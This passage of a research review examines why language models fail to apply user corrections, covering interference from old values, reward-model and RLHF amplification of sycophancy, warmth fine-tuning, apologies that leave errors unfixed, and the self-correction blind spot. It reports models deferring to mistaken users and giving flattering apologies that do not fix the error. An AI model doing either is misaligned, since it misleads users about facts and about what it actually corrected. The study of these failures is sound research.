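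Neither paper shows how much of the drop is strictly a failure of ability. Laban and colleagues did not tell the models that more information would follow, because they wanted to measure default behaviour. If a model would have waited when told to, its early guess was a habit, and Liu and colleagues' account of helpfulness training would explain the habit. The mediator's success also suggests a habit, provided that the mediator is no more capable than the assistant it helps, since its rules contain no answers to the tasks. The loss that remains with the mediator's help is more likely to be inability.

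### Old versions that get in the way

Models can have trouble dropping a superseded version even when the request is clear. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older information disrupts the recall of newer information. Wang and Sun (2025) tested for it in *Unable to Forget* by giving models a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and, later, "visual art: seascape". Each of the 46 categories received between 3 and 400 values, mixed in with those of the other categories. At the end, the model had to give the latest value for every category.

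Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates, *n*:

accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* log *n*

Accuracy therefore falls by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of *n*, so it drops about as much from 4 updates to 8 as from 100 to 200. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category, although models began to invent values when the number of updates was very high. The length of the text was not the main cause of the errors. With the stream held at a fixed length, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but less than 5% of its answers were right when it had to report all 46.

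Wang and Sun found that, among 30 open models, larger ones declined more slowly, but the length of the context window did not predict resistance to interference. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models and found no significant effect of size. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Models were better at recalling the *first* value, which they still got right 25% of the time with 300 values per category.

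The two findings on size conflict less than they seem to, because Chattaraj and Raj had to guess the sizes of many commercial models. They list GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at the same 2.5 trillion parameters, which can hardly be right. The Llama 3.1 models make a better comparison because their sizes are public. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, the model with 8 billion parameters scored 57 for resistance to old values, the 70-billion model 87 and the 405-billion model 57. So resistance may improve with size, but not steadily. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, so a language model need not be badly affected by old values.

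Users rarely correct the same detail 300 times. When each category had only three values, the average model was still right 94% of the time, so interference is a poor explanation for one failed correction about a delivery table. It is more plausible in a long coding session where the user has changed the same setting many times.

Telling the models to forget the old values made little difference. At 100 updates, it improved accuracy by less than ten points, and the errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. When Wang and Sun asked where the answer would be, the models correctly placed it at the end but were no better at retrieving it. So a model can explain a correction accurately and still fail to apply it.

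Wang and Sun did improve accuracy by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values and the assistant answered, followed by a new message introducing the remaining updates as a fresh task. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30–45. The fake exchange did not reveal any of the final values, so by Barnes's test the model had more ability than the plain instructions had brought out. Its accuracy still fell as the updates accumulated, and no prompt Wang and Sun tried prevented that.

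### Getting something out of the feedback

A model may keep track of the whole conversation and still fail to make full use of the user's complaint. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained about a reply, then asked models to improve the reply with or without the complaint. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. The smaller Qwen3-8B resolved it in 53% of cases with the complaint and 26% without.

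Feedback cut the larger model's failures by nearly two-thirds, from 30% to 11%, and the smaller model's by just over a third, from 74% to 47%. The smaller model gained more percentage points, but it also had more failures to fix. Measured by the share of failures fixed, the larger model used the feedback better. The two models come from different developers, so the difference may not be due to size.

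In real conversations, it is often unclear what the right fix would have been. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore also planted errors in good answers to maths, coding and logic questions, for example by replacing the name of the right software library with a wrong one. They then varied how much the feedback gave away:

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
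| Says there is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The 15-point difference between Qwen3-8B's last two scores suggests that the model could often make a fix when told how, even when it could not work out the fix from a description of the problem. In the remaining 19% of cases, it failed even when told how to fix the error. It may have misread the feedback, been unable to apply it, or resisted good advice, a pattern other researchers call feedback friction. The scores alone don't show which of these happened.

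The figures from real conversations should be treated with more caution than those for planted errors. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each issue had been resolved. Its agreement with a human check, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.81 on the planted errors but only 0.24 on the real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also left out complaints that expressed a personal preference, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, so their results provide little evidence about this common kind of misunderstanding.

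Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the revisions side by side. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, it preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. It did better on the planted errors, at 55% and 81%. The judge seemed to favour better style over corrected content, which would make it a poor source of ratings for preference training.

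## Trained deference to the user

A model may be able to handle a correction well and still defer to a user who is wrong. Preference training can teach this deference if raters sometimes choose a reply that agrees with the user over one that is correct.

### What raters and reward models favour

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted the workers' choices from those features. With the others held fixed, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among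 the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also helped an answer win.

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user. For each one, the model scored a reply that agreed with the user and a reply that corrected them. When the correction was a bare statement, the agreeing reply scored higher 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The team had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts, so these replies were unusually persuasive. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

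Using this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that the team measured, but using it to train Claude 2 by reinforcement learning increased some kinds. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

More recent reward models have a similar fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five of them, using only questions where the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored that answer in 24–63% of cases. Ignorance cannot explain this, since each model had scored the right answer highest without the suggestion. Fein and colleagues tried removing an "agreement" direction from the models' activations, but they could not reduce agreement with mistaken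 users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or doing other damage.

### How training amplifies a small preference

A slight lean in the reward can become a strong habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. RLHF usually balances two aims: earning a high reward and staying close to the model's original behaviour. If training balanced them perfectly, the new model's probability of giving reply *y* in conversation *x* would be

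π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

where π_base is the probability before this training, *r* is the reward, and β sets how firmly training holds the model to its old behaviour. A smaller β allows a bigger change. (Shapira and colleagues write exp(β*r*), so their β is the inverse of this one.)

Suppose the delivery table is correct and the manager, looking down the wrong column, says that it is wrong. Before preference training, the model agrees with the manager 20% of the time and politely corrects the manager 80% of the time. The reward model gives agreement 1.0 and correction 0.5, and β is 0.25:

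| Reply | Probability before | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Probability × exp(reward/β) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.2 | 1.0 | 54.6 | 10.9 | 65% |
| Corrects | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 35% |

Agreement has risen from one reply in five to about two in three. Raters don't have to be very biased to produce such a reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning comparisons into rewards, a reward gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing reply in only 62% of comparisons.

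Training has multiplied the odds of agreement by about 7.4, so how often the model agrees now depends heavily on how often it agreed before. A model that originally agreed once in a thousand times would still agree less than 1% of the time. Deference is therefore easiest to train on questions where the model was already unsure, so weak knowledge and a trained habit of deferring will often occur together.

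With many possible replies, agreement becomes more likely exactly when the average of exp(*r*/β) is higher among the agreeing replies than among the correcting ones. When β is large, this depends on which group has the higher average reward, but when β is small, a few very highly rewarded replies can outweigh the rest. Suppose 95% of the agreeing replies get a reward of 0.3 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, get 1.5. The average reward for agreeing is then 0.36, less than the 0.5 for a correction. At β = 1, agreement falls from 20% to 19%, but at β = 0.25 it rises from 20% to 44%.

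Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they used a reward model to choose the best of several replies, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others. So the same training can make a model more deferential on some questions and less on others, and an average over all of them may hide both effects.

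Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a mistaken user. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages of exp(*r*/β). In the delivery example, that is 0.25 × ln(54.6/7.4), or 0.5, which makes the two rewards equal and returns agreement to 20%. They prove that this changes the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty leaves the original 20% in place, and to apply it, developers must reliably detect agreement and tell when the user is wrong. They can tell when the user is wrong on exam questions, but this is much harder for a complaint about a table, where penalising agreement with a manager who was right would teach the model to ignore good corrections.

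### How far human raters are to blame

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, doubt that raters generally reward flattery. They used a language model to grade how agreeable the replies were in three datasets of human preferences between replies, including the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

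These figures weaken the idea that people simply like flattery, but they do not rule out preference data as a cause of deference, because the tilting formula turns small gaps into larger ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the comparisons without training models on them, and they note that a model may learn that agreement is rewarded even from data full of valid claims.

They also found that an AI judge can create the same pressure. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small Llama model to score well under instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. On average, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately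 in 39.9% of test cases, against 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. The effect was small, even though the team had chosen values likely to produce it. For 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in either direction.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* gives more direct evidence by following one model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the stage where it learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and stayed high afterwards. Across 15 further training runs, the trained model became more sycophantic when the preferred answers came from a more sycophantic model than the rejected answers did. Deference can therefore pass from one model to another without a human rater rewarding it.

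### The warmth experiment

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether changing only a model's manner could make it defer to users. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing their meaning or factual accuracy. They then retrained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) to imitate the rewritten replies.

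The team then asked the original and warm models questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Sometimes they added a false belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." With a false belief added, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user also expressed an emotion, the difference was 12.1 points.

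Deference accounts for only part of the 11 points. The warm models also made about 7 points more errors when the user expressed no belief, so the user's mistaken belief adds roughly 4.

Several controls suggest that the models had not lost their general abilities:

- Warm and original models scored about the same on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
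- Both versions refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the training had not simply broken the models' safeguards.
- The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the rise in errors on the plain questions, from 7.4 points to 7.0.
- Three of the models also learned from the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

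The team also told three of the original models to be warm, without retraining them. Accuracy often fell again, though by a smaller amount and less consistently. An instruction cannot delete knowledge from a model's parameters. The same model could answer correctly without the instruction and incorrectly with it, which fits the definition of a dispositional failure. Together with the cold-style control, this result is strong evidence that training can change how a model responds to a mistaken user without removing its ability to respond well. The case is weakest for Llama-8b, which did lose some ability. The extra errors on plain questions are also a reason for caution, because a neutral prompt is supposed to reveal what a model can do.

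The experiment trained models to imitate example replies, so it does not show that preference training produces the same habit. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it might, if raters reward warmth over correctness. The users in the experiment also stated the false belief at the start rather than objecting to an earlier answer. The results do not show whether the models were seeking approval or giving the user's opinion too much weight as evidence.

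### Agreement, apology and praise

A model can sound deferential after a correction without changing its answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports how 14 models responded to objections ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". A language model classified the 32,340 replies. In 85% of them, the model apologised, praised the user or sided with the user in some other way. Yet in 65% of all replies, it fully kept its original claim. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the claim, compared with 68% of replies without one.

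Apologies became more common as the objections got harsher, rising from 22.5% of replies to the mildest to 42.4% of replies to the strongest. This suggests that the models apologize mostly in response to the user's tone. They were not necessarily wrong to keep their claims. On the purely factual questions, about 96% of the first answers were correct, so the apologies there were usually unwarranted.

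The three responses may also have different causes inside the model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared praise, agreement with a user's false claim and agreement with a true one. They used sums and simple facts that the models got right under a neutral prompt. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activations when the behaviour was present, subtracted the average when it was absent, and used the difference as a steering direction. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model accept more wrong claims but hardly changed how often it praised the user or agreed with true claims. Praise could be increased separately in the same way.

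Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong had almost the same direction in the model's early layers, but nearly unrelated directions by layer 25. The model therefore seems to represent whether the user is right, even when it agrees either way. The study did not cover apologies, but its results suggest that training a model to stop flattering people would not necessarily stop it from giving in to them.

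Users may nevertheless like apologies. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT logs of 36 undergraduates. Apologies from ChatGPT predicted a student's return the following week better than any completed task did. This is only a correlation in a small group, and students who complain may simply be more committed users. Ammari and colleagues think students valued seeing ChatGPT acknowledge and repair a failure.

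In the original delivery case, where the manager is right, raters who like apologies can leave the table wrong. Suppose they give 1.0 to any reply that opens with "You're right, I'm sorry" and 0.5 to any other, without checking the order of the rows. With β at 0.25 again and some invented starting probabilities, the formula gives:

| Reply to "No, that's the wrong date" | Before training | After training |
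|---|---|---|
| Apologises and re-sorts the table | 30% | 46% |
| Apologises and leaves the order unchanged | 30% | 46% |
| Re-sorts without apologising | 30% | 6% |
| Neither apologises nor re-sorts | 10% | 2% |

Training raised the share of replies with apologies from 60% to 92% and lowered the share with sorted tables from 60% to 52%. No rater preferred a wrong table. The share of sorted tables fell because training favoured apologies, and in this example apologetic replies were less likely to include the fix. If both kinds of reply had been equally likely to include it, the share of sorted tables would have stayed at 60% while apologies still rose. If the raters had checked the rows and given the extra half point for sorting the table, the same training would have raised the share of sorted tables to 92%.

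## Overconfidence and persistence in the first answer

If the model returns the manager's second table in the same order and without an apology, a wish to please is an unlikely explanation. The model may have been overconfident in its first reading of the request. But keeping an answer is sometimes right, so to call it a fault, a tester has to know how confident the model was at first and how much the objection should have changed that confidence.

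### The pull of a visible first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured both. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second message then gave another language model's answer and that adviser's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The adviser was fictitious, so the team could make it agree with Gemma, disagree or give no answer. The team left Gemma's first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

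A language model has no record of its first answer outside the text it is given, so the team could record that answer and then remove it from the text. This would not work with people, because they remember what they just said. The team measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match how often answers with those probabilities were right.

Gemma's final choice differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When an adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Even without advice, showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information about the city.

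Gemma's bias toward the visible answer disappeared when the team told it that the answer came from a different model. It then departed from that answer about as often as when it could not see it (33.2% and 31.3%). Gemma was not just copying the visible answer, because it switched 74.5% of the time when asked to pick the even number from a pair and shown the wrong choice as its own. The bias was also about as strong for invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so it did not come from favoring text in the conversation over facts in the model's parameters.

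This is good evidence for a disposition. The relabelled prompt contained no extra information about the cities, yet Gemma stopped favouring the visible answer, so it was already able to give that answer no special weight. The even-number task also supports this, because Gemma could do it perfectly but kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time when that answer appeared to be its own.

### Too sure and too easily swayed

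Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma with an ideal observer, which updates its confidence by Bayes's rule. If a model has confidence *p* in its answer and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, its confidence should become

*p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*)

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63% and it should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. In the example, a shift 2.58 times as large would lower the model's confidence to 37%, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

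The table gives Gemma's final confidence in its first answer compared with the ideal observer's, in percentage points:

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

Gemma can both keep its first answer too readily and abandon it too easily because two biases push its confidence in opposite directions. Having its own answer in context makes it overconfident, and disagreement lowers its confidence too much. An ordinary chat includes both the answer and the objection, so the biases partly cancel. Gemma still overreacted to disagreement by a factor of 2 in that condition, but the boost from its own answer more than offset this, leaving it slightly overconfident on average.

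Whether a model changes its answer also depends on its initial confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma nearly always switched if its confidence was below a certain threshold and seldom switched if it was above. The threshold was 96% when the adviser was right 70% of the time and 77% when the adviser was right half the time, although advice no better than chance should not have changed Gemma's answer at all. Because the threshold is so sharp, a model may readily accept correction on one question and reject it on the next.

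The ideal observer calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of Gemma's, although according to the prompt both models had learned from the same data. This makes the exact ratio of 2.58 less certain. Gemma's response to the coin-toss adviser is still an error, because such advice gives no reason to change an answer held with more than 50% confidence.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured their own answers when they could see them. Kumaran and colleagues, who have since published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, suggest that RLHF may have made models too sensitive to criticism, but they did not compare models trained with and without it. Deference learned from approval would explain that sensitivity, but not why models also favour their own answers.

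### The self-correction blind spot

A model's own mistakes also get gentler treatment than other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's reply already begins "The answer is 3" because Tsui inserted those words. The model then continues from there. The measure is

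blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but only 20% after its own would have a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without long written reasoning, on errors ranging from trivial sums to multi-step maths. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%, to roughly 7%.

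These models had the knowledge to fix the errors, because they fixed the same errors in the user's text. The effect of "Wait" also suggests an existing ability by Barnes's test.

Tsui attributes the habit to the examples that developers train models on after pretraining, most of which are polished answers without corrections. In five common collections, the median example contained none of the words that tend to signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". Reasoning models learn from text that is full of such words, and they have little or no blind spot. Tsui also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. The tests were about maths but more than 98% of the training examples were not, so the improvement suggests that the model already had the ability to correct itself.

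The blind spot therefore looks like a disposition. A model could acquire it without being rewarded for pleasing anyone, just by imitating answers that were right from the start.

More than one mechanism may be involved. In two small models, Tsui found a direction in the activations that separates the user's text from the model's own. Steering the activations toward the pattern for user text made the models correct more of their own errors. But the word "Wait" hardly moved the activations along that direction, so it must prompt correction in some other way.

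The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui planted, often in problems the model would have found easy, so it doesn't estimate how many real mistakes a model could fix. When Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and not corrected, and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8%. The models therefore knew enough to catch at least that share. They may not have known enough to catch the others, in which case prompting would not help.

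Nobody objects to the error in Tsui's main test, either, and an objection from the manager might itself work like "Wait". In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing such an objection. They planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning, then told the model to check its reasoning and identify any mistake. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never named the planted error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but named it 87% of the time when the team repeated the same words in a block labelled as memory. Labelling the claim as a user message or tool output often helped too. At least one new label produced a clear improvement in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, though each result rests on only 30 problems.

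Chen and colleagues tested whether repeating the error worked only by drawing attention to it. When they repeated it inside the reasoning of another model, Qwen2.5-72B, the rate rose by only 7 points. General warnings that earlier thoughts might be wrong also did little. These results support the view that the label itself matters.

The final answers barely improved, however, because the models had often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong step, which is the reverse of apologizing for an error without fixing it. This omission doesn't matter to a user who only needs the right result. The blind spot Tsui found is more serious because Tsui counted wrong final answers.

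### Whether generating text causes the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a rival explanation based on how models produce text. As a model writes, its internal state at each step affects its state at the next, so a disturbance caused by an error can fade or persist. They describe the effect of a small change at step *t* with a matrix *J*ₜ, and multiply these matrices to get the effect over a whole passage:

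*F* = *J*₁*J*₂ … *J*_T

The spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, determines whether repeated application of *F* makes disturbances shrink or grow. According to Petrova and Vejsiu, if ρ is at least 1, the error persists in the model's state and distorts its later judgment, so the model cannot detect it. If ρ is below 1, the disturbance fades and this blind spot does not arise. They say an error in the user's message avoids this problem because it arrives as fixed text.

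Their measurements fit the pattern. They estimate ρ at 1.31 for a Llama model and 1.22 for a Qwen model, both with blind spots above 60%. For two reasoning models, they estimate ρ at 0.81 and 0.74, with blind spots below 10%. But the reasoning models were also trained differently, so Tsui's explanation predicts the same result.

Tsui's experiment poses a basic problem for this explanation. Tsui inserted even the "internal" errors as fixed text, so the model did not generate the words "The answer is 3" in either condition. It still failed to correct them when they appeared in its own reply.

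The account of "Wait" does not hold up either. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a word triggers correction if its effect on the model's state, κ, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). The models that are supposed to have the blind spot are those with ρ of at least 1, but for them this threshold is zero or negative, and Petrova and Vejsiu concede that it is "vacuous" there. They explain Tsui's result using ρ = 0.95, but their theory predicts no blind spot for "Wait" to remove at that value. In their proof, they derive that κ must be *below* the threshold and then conclude that it must be above it. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% for their four models, but the separate figures for those models average about 36%.

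Tsui's explanation is therefore much better supported. Petrova and Vejsiu themselves say that training can raise or lower ρ, so even if they were right about the mechanism, training could still explain why only some models have the blind spot.

### Ten attempts with good feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much detailed feedback helps a model correct its answers under nearly ideal conditions. A model tried to solve a problem, and if it failed, a second model wrote feedback for it. The second model could see the correct answer and, for some of the tests, a full worked solution. Software removed the final answer from the feedback but left the guidance on individual steps. The first model could then try again, up to ten times in all, with every earlier attempt and comment still in its prompt.

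The team ran this on nine problem sets with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three Llama models. Detailed feedback worked much better than a bare "The answer is wrong!" On AIME, a set of 30 hard competition maths problems, it raised the final score of Llama 4 Maverick by 26.7 percentage points, to 73.3%. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and then scores levelled off. The team estimated the score a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback. Even the best models finished 15–25% short of that score on AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

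Another language model sorted the failures that remained for the two versions of Claude. It attributed some to poor feedback and 62.8–100% to "feedback resistance", depending on the version and the test. Human checkers agreed with its labels 96% of the time. "Feedback resistance" covers any failure to use clear and accurate feedback, so it would include a model that could not follow the feedback, even though the name suggests unwillingness.

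Jiang and colleagues looked for several possible causes and found little sign of them:

- Models that gave their first answer with high confidence were no less likely to end up with the right one.
- On questions about people and things, popularity on Wikipedia, a rough guide to how often they appear in training data, did not predict how well a model used feedback.
- Problems that needed more reasoning steps did not produce noticeably more resistance.
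- Different models got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of unusually hard questions was not responsible.

Jiang and colleagues' result on confidence appears to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma's initial confidence strongly predicted whether it would change its answer. But the two teams measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues used the model's confidence in one of two options to predict whether it would change its answer. Jiang and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the words and numbers in the first reply, and looked at whether the model eventually got the answer right. They also never hid the earlier attempts, so the influence of a visible first answer remains a possible cause.

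Some results do look like persistence. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong. A model needs no expert knowledge to avoid this; it only has to keep track of the rejected options. Old answers could interfere with that, but Chattaraj and Raj found the interference mild when there were only a few. Making the replies more random helped little by itself. Scores did rise when the team also drew 25 answers at a time and discarded any the model had already tried, though they still fell short of the target. On multiple-choice questions, some of that rise would come from elimination alone.

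Other results look more like a lack of ability. No model got more than 20% right after ten attempts at multiplying five-digit numbers by the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic. With ordinary multiplication, both versions of Claude became nearly perfect, so they could use feedback well when they understood the task well.

Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether inability or trained disposition made the models resist correction, because their test measured only whether the feedback worked, not whether a model understood it or could carry out the repair. They suspect a mixture of trouble understanding feedback, following instructions and updating beliefs, but say they lack a definitive explanation. They also could not afford to train the models to be more receptive, which might have shown whether the ability was already there. All of their models were instruction-tuned, so the results cannot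 show whether training after pretraining caused the resistance.

### Commands and conversation

One study, Cataneo's *Resisting Correction* (2026), does attribute the failure to take correction to later training. Cataneo tested two versions of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B: the base model, which has had only pretraining, and the "instruct" version that developers use for chat. Each model answered school maths problems and then received a hint about how confident it should be, such as 25%. Cataneo then asked for its confidence in several ways, including telling it to report the number in the hint and simply asking, "How confident are you?"

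For low hints, which averaged 25%, the instruct model reported 25% when ordered to and 65% when asked conversationally. Its conversational answers were almost uncorrelated with the hints (a correlation of 0.036). Cataneo concludes that the model can use corrections but that RLHF has made it ignore them in natural conversation.

That conclusion needs a comparison with the base model on the conversational question, and Cataneo's table of results does not include one. A graph shows the base model complying perfectly in conversation, but the line carries the label "Baseline" and no measurements appear to support it. The results for the other three prompts are mixed:

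| Prompt | Base model's excess over a low hint | Instruct model's excess over a low hint |
|---|---|---|
| Report the number in the hint | 0 points | 0 points |
| Explain the number, then report it | 0 points | 17 points |
| Choose the lower value | 62 points | 0 points |
| "How confident are you?" | Not reported | 40 points |

The instruct model did worse than the base model on one of the three shared prompts and far better on another. Its excess averaged about 6 points across all three, compared with about 21 for the base model. Even a complete comparison would not isolate the effect of preference training, because turning a base model into a chat model normally also involves instruction tuning.

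It is also doubtful that the conversational answers were failures. A model ordered to report 25% can comply by copying the number. "How confident are you?" is a request for the model's own view, so the model may not have been able to tell that the user wanted the hint repeated. Neither request was about the answer to the maths problem, and stated confidence is a poor substitute for that answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, while its probabilities are a better guide to whether the answer is right.

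*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), a broader comparison of base and instruct models, gives the idea some support. It tested matched pairs from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Beliefs were more stable in the instruct version in 77.8% of comparisons, though more stable beliefs are not necessarily a fault. The size of the difference varied widely, and sometimes the base version was more stable.

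Training can make a model persist in a wrong answer, though. In one experiment in *Resist and Update* (2026), a model was trained only on examples that rewarded standing firm under pressure. It then resisted pressure in every test, including tests with wordings that were not in its training examples. But when it was given real evidence that its answer was wrong, it changed the answer only 1% of the time. Developers who try to train away deference could therefore end up with a model that ignores corrections even when they are right.

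## Behavioural tests that separate the two causes

A failed correction can look the same whether the model couldn't use it or could have but did something else. To separate the two causes, testers ask the same model the same question more than once, changing one thing about the conversation each time. They can leave out the user's objection, vary whether it is justified, ask for the opposite answer, or give the model more help.

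### Asking without an objection

The tester first asks the model a question with a neutral prompt, then adds a user's objection and keeps everything else the same. A model that lacks the ability should do badly both times, whereas a model with a habit of giving way should answer correctly until the user objects.

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, built a matrix from this comparison. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5.4 mini the same 200 multiple-choice questions in six languages. Half came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and half from a translated version of the MMLU exam. In separate trials, they followed the model's answer with a flat statement that it was incorrect, a claim that most people disagreed, a mild "Are you sure?" or an emotional appeal. None of these objections suggested another answer.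 The matrix crosses competence (was the first answer right?) with sycophancy (did the model change it?). On the MMLU questions, the trials divided as follows:

| Model | Robust (right, kept) | True sycophancy (right, changed) | Honest uncertainty (wrong, kept) | Uninformed deference (wrong, changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.0% | 32.1% | 7.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.6% | 28.2% | 11.3% | 23.9% |
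| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.9% | 18.6% | 6.4% | 14.1% |

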